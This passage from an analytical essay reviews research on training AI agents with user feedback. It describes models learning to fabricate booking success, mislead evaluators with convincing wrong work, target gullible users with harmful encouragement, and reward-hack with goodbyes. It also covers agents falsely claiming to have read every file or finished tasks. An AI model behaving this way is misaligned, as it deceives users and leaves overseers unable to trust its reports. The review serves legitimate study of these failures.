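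*SWE-WhatIf*'s own simulator made this mistake in only 5.6% of runs. But the paper assumes that recorded users accepted any result they didn't object to, and acknowledges that they may have been dissatisfied without saying so. It also takes each task's goals from the point where the recorded session ended, even though the user may have stopped before getting what they wanted.

A Stanford database entry for *SWE-chat* applies a similar rule to 31,930 user requests. It labels the agent's answer 0 if the user pushes back in the next message and 1 ("accepted") if the user doesn't. An answer that misled the user is therefore still labeled 1 if the user moves on without objecting.

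## Experiments on users who approve of work that failed

Users who wrongly believe that an agent succeeded are hard to find in recorded sessions. Experiments can identify them because the researchers know whether the work succeeded and can compare that with what each user believed.

### Training that makes wrong work harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model better at its task or only better at winning approval. They trained two small models with RLHF and had people judge each model's work from before and after the training, without knowing which was which.

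In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The evaluators were experienced readers and programming students, and they earned more for correct judgments.

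For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They used this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

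| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work that evaluators approved, before and after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

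The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. In the reading task, both models made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing.

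When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

These figures give a rough idea of d, the probability in the worked example that a user notices a failure. Evaluators caught about 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% afterwards. If the example's other numbers stayed the same, that drop would raise the share of silent endings from 75.4% to 80.9%, even though the agent solved no more tasks. Real users may catch fewer errors than these evaluators, whose job was to look for them, but a developer can also spend longer than the evaluators' ten minutes checking a program.

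The programming experiment didn't include a completion message. The evaluators approved bad programs because of the code itself, so even an agent with neutral reports could learn to produce work that passes a quick check. The arguments in the reading task are closer to completion messages, since the model wrote them to defend its answer.

### A booking agent that hides an error

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested false reports of success directly. In one simulated task, a user asks an assistant to book something, such as a flight. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error that the user can't see.

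A language model simulated the users and rated the assistant's replies. It tended to rate them negatively when the assistant mentioned the error and positively when the assistant claimed the booking had gone through. The researchers then trained the assistant on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process several times. The assistant learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it ignored the error and asked for more information, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea.

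The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the data before training. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If the user then left, a company that counted silent endings as successes would record one whether the assistant had lied about the booking or discouraged it.

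In a separate task, simulated users talked to a therapy chatbot. The researchers made a small share of these users gullible, so that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. At that rate, a random audit of 100 conversations would include no gullible users about 13% of the time, and three or fewer about 86% of the time.

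Williams and colleagues didn't test this kind of targeting in the booking task. A coding agent might similarly learn which developers never run the code, but that is an inference from the therapy results.

Standard tests may also miss the change. The trained models often scored about the same as before on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), even when they had learned to behave badly in the training tasks.

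The main limitation is that the users weren't real. The researchers set up the booking task so that honesty about the error usually earned a worse rating than a lie. The experiment shows that, under that condition, a model that has been through safety training can learn to lie on its own. It didn't measure how often real customers punish honest reports of failure.

### Ratings before and after people learn the outcome

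The experiment by Liang and colleagues separates how satisfied people feel from how much they benefit. In their main task, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the details of three products, but the customer has to ask about them.

They define the customer's true utility as follows:

- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product without the required feature
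- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid

A customer who pays $1,250 when another suitable television costs $1,000 therefore gets 0.8.

The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on feedback given right after the conversation. They trained another on feedback given after the evaluator was shown whether the purchased product had the required feature, which they call partial hindsight. For both versions, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback.

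In one set of runs, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight scored only 0.41 for satisfaction, but its average utility was 0.18. A company that chose between the two by satisfaction would pick the one that left its customers worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

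The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told one such falsehood to a customer who needed a television that could play 3D movies. It said that all three televisions could, although the product data didn't show whether the cheapest one could. She bought the cheapest. The other version told its customer that the cheapest television's 3D capability wasn't specified.

#### The test with real people

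The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, half using each one. Participants chose which questions to ask, read answers prepared in advance, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, while non-buyers received no new information. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could keep or return the product.

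| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so anyone who ended an A/B test there would have judged the two chatbots equally good. For the version trained on immediate feedback, the researchers found no significant correlation between a person's first rating and how much they benefited, so the rating was close to useless as a guide to benefit. They did find a significant correlation for the other version.

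The purchases were hypothetical, and the buyers learned within minutes whether the product met their requirement. Still, this is stronger evidence about misled users than the simulations alone, because real people gave good ratings and then changed their minds when they saw the outcome.

#### Whether simulated outcomes can replace real ones

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can be imperfect as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because then the chatbot can't raise its reward by telling the customer something false. As evidence, they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own much smaller model, and utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

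In a comparison with people across ten scenarios, the simulated customer's preference between two chatbots matched the majority's every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few, and the outcome in each is simple to work out because it depends on whether the television has the feature.

The developer's import would be harder to simulate. A simulator would have to predict how the script handles a supplier's unusual dates and whether the database account has the right permissions. It also could not rely on the agent's completion message, because it would then reward false reports, as misled users do. Running the import on a copy of the database would remove some of this guesswork, but the account might have permissions on the copy that it lacks on the real database.

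The researchers acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. They didn't train any model on feedback from people who had experienced real consequences, so the experiment can't show how closely simulated hindsight matches real hindsight.

### Meta's model learns to say goodbye

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model with a reward based on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users of its chatbot can add to a message. The paper calls these reactions implicit signals, but users give them on purpose, so they are closer to ratings than to sessions that end without feedback. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

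Meta chose the heart reaction partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. The model's average prediction had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

They then trained new versions to earn hearts as well as high scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million messages per version:

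| Weight on hearts in training | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is an increase from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages.

The reward hacking took the form of warm closing phrases. The model with the highest weight overused "bye, sending love!" and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In one example, a trained model answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The models learned this behavior because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data.

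Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as whether the user needed anything else, whereas Composer asked extra questions. A user whose chatbot has just said goodbye is less likely to write back, whether or not she got what she needed. If a company also counted silent endings as successes, the goodbyes would probably raise that count too, though Meta didn't test this.

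The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot turns down a request. Such a model could also give a low score to an agent that honestly says it couldn't repair the import. But the paper doesn't measure false claims of success, so it can't show whether training on hearts made the chatbot less truthful.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two together. That would stop a cheerful goodbye from making up for an unhelpful answer. However, a helpfulness judge that saw only the conversation could still accept a false claim.

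### How often agents misreport their work

The experiments described so far used chatbots or small models. More recent studies examine the reports written by agents that people use for real work, though each study measures something slightly different.

#### Claims to have read every file

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review a set of files and explain what the review had covered. The five tasks included a security audit and a check on whether a payments service was ready to release. All the files fit within each model's memory limit, and the instructions put no pressure on the agents to cheat. The researchers then checked the agents' tool calls to see which files they had opened.

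Their standard was lenient. A file counted as read if a single line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's results. Even so, the 12 models skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. A language model then read each final report and classified how it described the gap. Here are five of the models and the overall result:

| Model | Runs with a skipped file | Agent admitted the gap | Agent didn't mention it | Agent falsely claimed a full review |
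|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

The last three columns are shares of the runs with a skipped file. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but its reports usually didn't mention the skipped file, which would leave a user no better informed than a false claim would. Counting only explicit false claims would make the model look much more honest than it was.

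The researchers had hidden defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Some of that difference is expected, because an agent can't report a problem in a file it never opened. The false claim matters because it implies that nobody needs to check those files.

Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents made them cover more files. Most reviews that were still incomplete had misleading reports.

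#### Reports from real coding sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports sampled from *SWE-chat*, one per session, with the agent's earlier messages and tool calls. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported.

The 37% is much higher than Transluce's figure of about 2%, which covers only severe misrepresentations of success. Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported claim about the work, including a wrong explanation of why a fix was needed. An unsupported claim can turn out to be true. The 37% is therefore not the share of reports in which an agent claimed success after failing.

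To see what kinds of claims agents get wrong, the researchers collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent said its change would make sure certain database tables existed, but the developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found its code was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment.

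These cases can show what false reports look like once someone notices them, but they leave out users who never noticed. The sample of 435 doesn't have that problem because it didn't depend on a complaint.

#### Admissions of failure

*AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building and improving other agents. Nine final reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The records did not contradict any of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure.

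The numbers are small, but they suggest that a company can trust an agent's admission of failure much more than its claim of success. This is a reason not to penalize honest reports of failure in training, since doing so would remove the more reliable of these two signals.

Agents may also misreport because they have no good way to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight model configurations repair tasks and blocked some of the tasks, for instance by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could fix the problem, the agent collected enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% it kept going until it ran out of steps. Some agents also claimed success that the records didn't support.

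Giving the agent a tool for asking a human to take over, and instructions for using it, reduced the share that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The agent nearly always named the obstacle in its requests, but in 35.7% of them it only partly described what it had done and checked. If the developer's import failed because of a database permission, she might learn what to ask the administrator for but not whether the date repair works.

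#### What the laboratories report

AI companies also look for this behavior and report on it in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models score false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from other agents without checking them. These disclosures show that the companies consider the problem real, but the disclosures don't provide a common rate for comparing models.

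### How soon users notice

To choose a sensible observation window, a company needs to know how long users take to discover a failure, but none of these studies measures that. Yang and colleagues come closest, finding that once a user had challenged a false or unsupported claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The 12.71 minutes exclude the gaps between an agent's message and the user's next one. If the developer discovered the failed import after eleven hours, those hours wouldn't be included.

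In the other experiments, the researchers set the timing in advance. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had to decide within three or ten minutes, and buyers in Liang and colleagues' study learned the outcome when the researchers told them. These studies show how many people miss a failure under set conditions, but not how many would have found it by the next day.

There is some indirect evidence about how often users object. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 reporting problems that an earlier study had identified through developers' objections. According to Smyth and colleagues, that study covered 20,574 sessions. If all the problems came from those sessions, there were about six per hundred sessions. By comparison, more than a third of the sampled reports contained a false or unsupported claim.

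This is a rough comparison between different samples, and developers have no reason to object to a harmless exaggeration. Still, it suggests that most such claims draw no recorded objection. We can't tell from it how many users were misled, because some may have noticed and said nothing.

### The missing experiment on silence

The effect in the worked example is still a prediction, because none of these researchers trained an agent on silent endings and then measured how often its completion messages were false. They have shown that training on approval can make people accept more wrong work, and that a model can learn to lie about a hidden failure when simulated users reward the lie. They have also shown that agents in current use often misreport what they did, but it is an inference that training on user behavior is the cause.

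Other explanations are plausible. Automated graders may reward a confident report just as users do, and a model may learn to sound as if it has finished by imitating text in which people announce finished work. Chen and colleagues attribute agents' persistence to training that rewards completing tasks, but they tested existing models and didn't compare training methods. Smyth and colleagues also tested existing models, so their results can't show which part of the training led to the false claims.

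Users' impressions don't settle the question either. In the forum post *Scientific Skepticism*, Dirk_Stockton complained that Cursor's replies usually end by saying that the problem is completely fixed. Another participant answered that the tone came from the underlying model and gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4 as an example. If so, the complaint isn't evidence about the effects of training on Cursor's own users.

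Results for ratings might not apply to sessions that end silently, because people may react differently to the same message when they aren't asked to rate it. Suppose the booking assistant truthfully says that the airline's system returned an error. A customer who has to rate the reply may give it a thumbs-down because she still has no ticket. Without a rating request, she may close the window and phone the airline. Training on ratings would then discourage the honest message, while training that counts silent endings as successes would reward it.

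Training on silence could also make the problem worse, because a vague reply that makes a customer give up earns no thumbs-up but may still count as a success. Whether it produces more false reports than training on ratings depends on how often real users write back after an honest failure (c in the worked example) and after a false claim (d). None of these experiments measures both rates for users who are free to leave.
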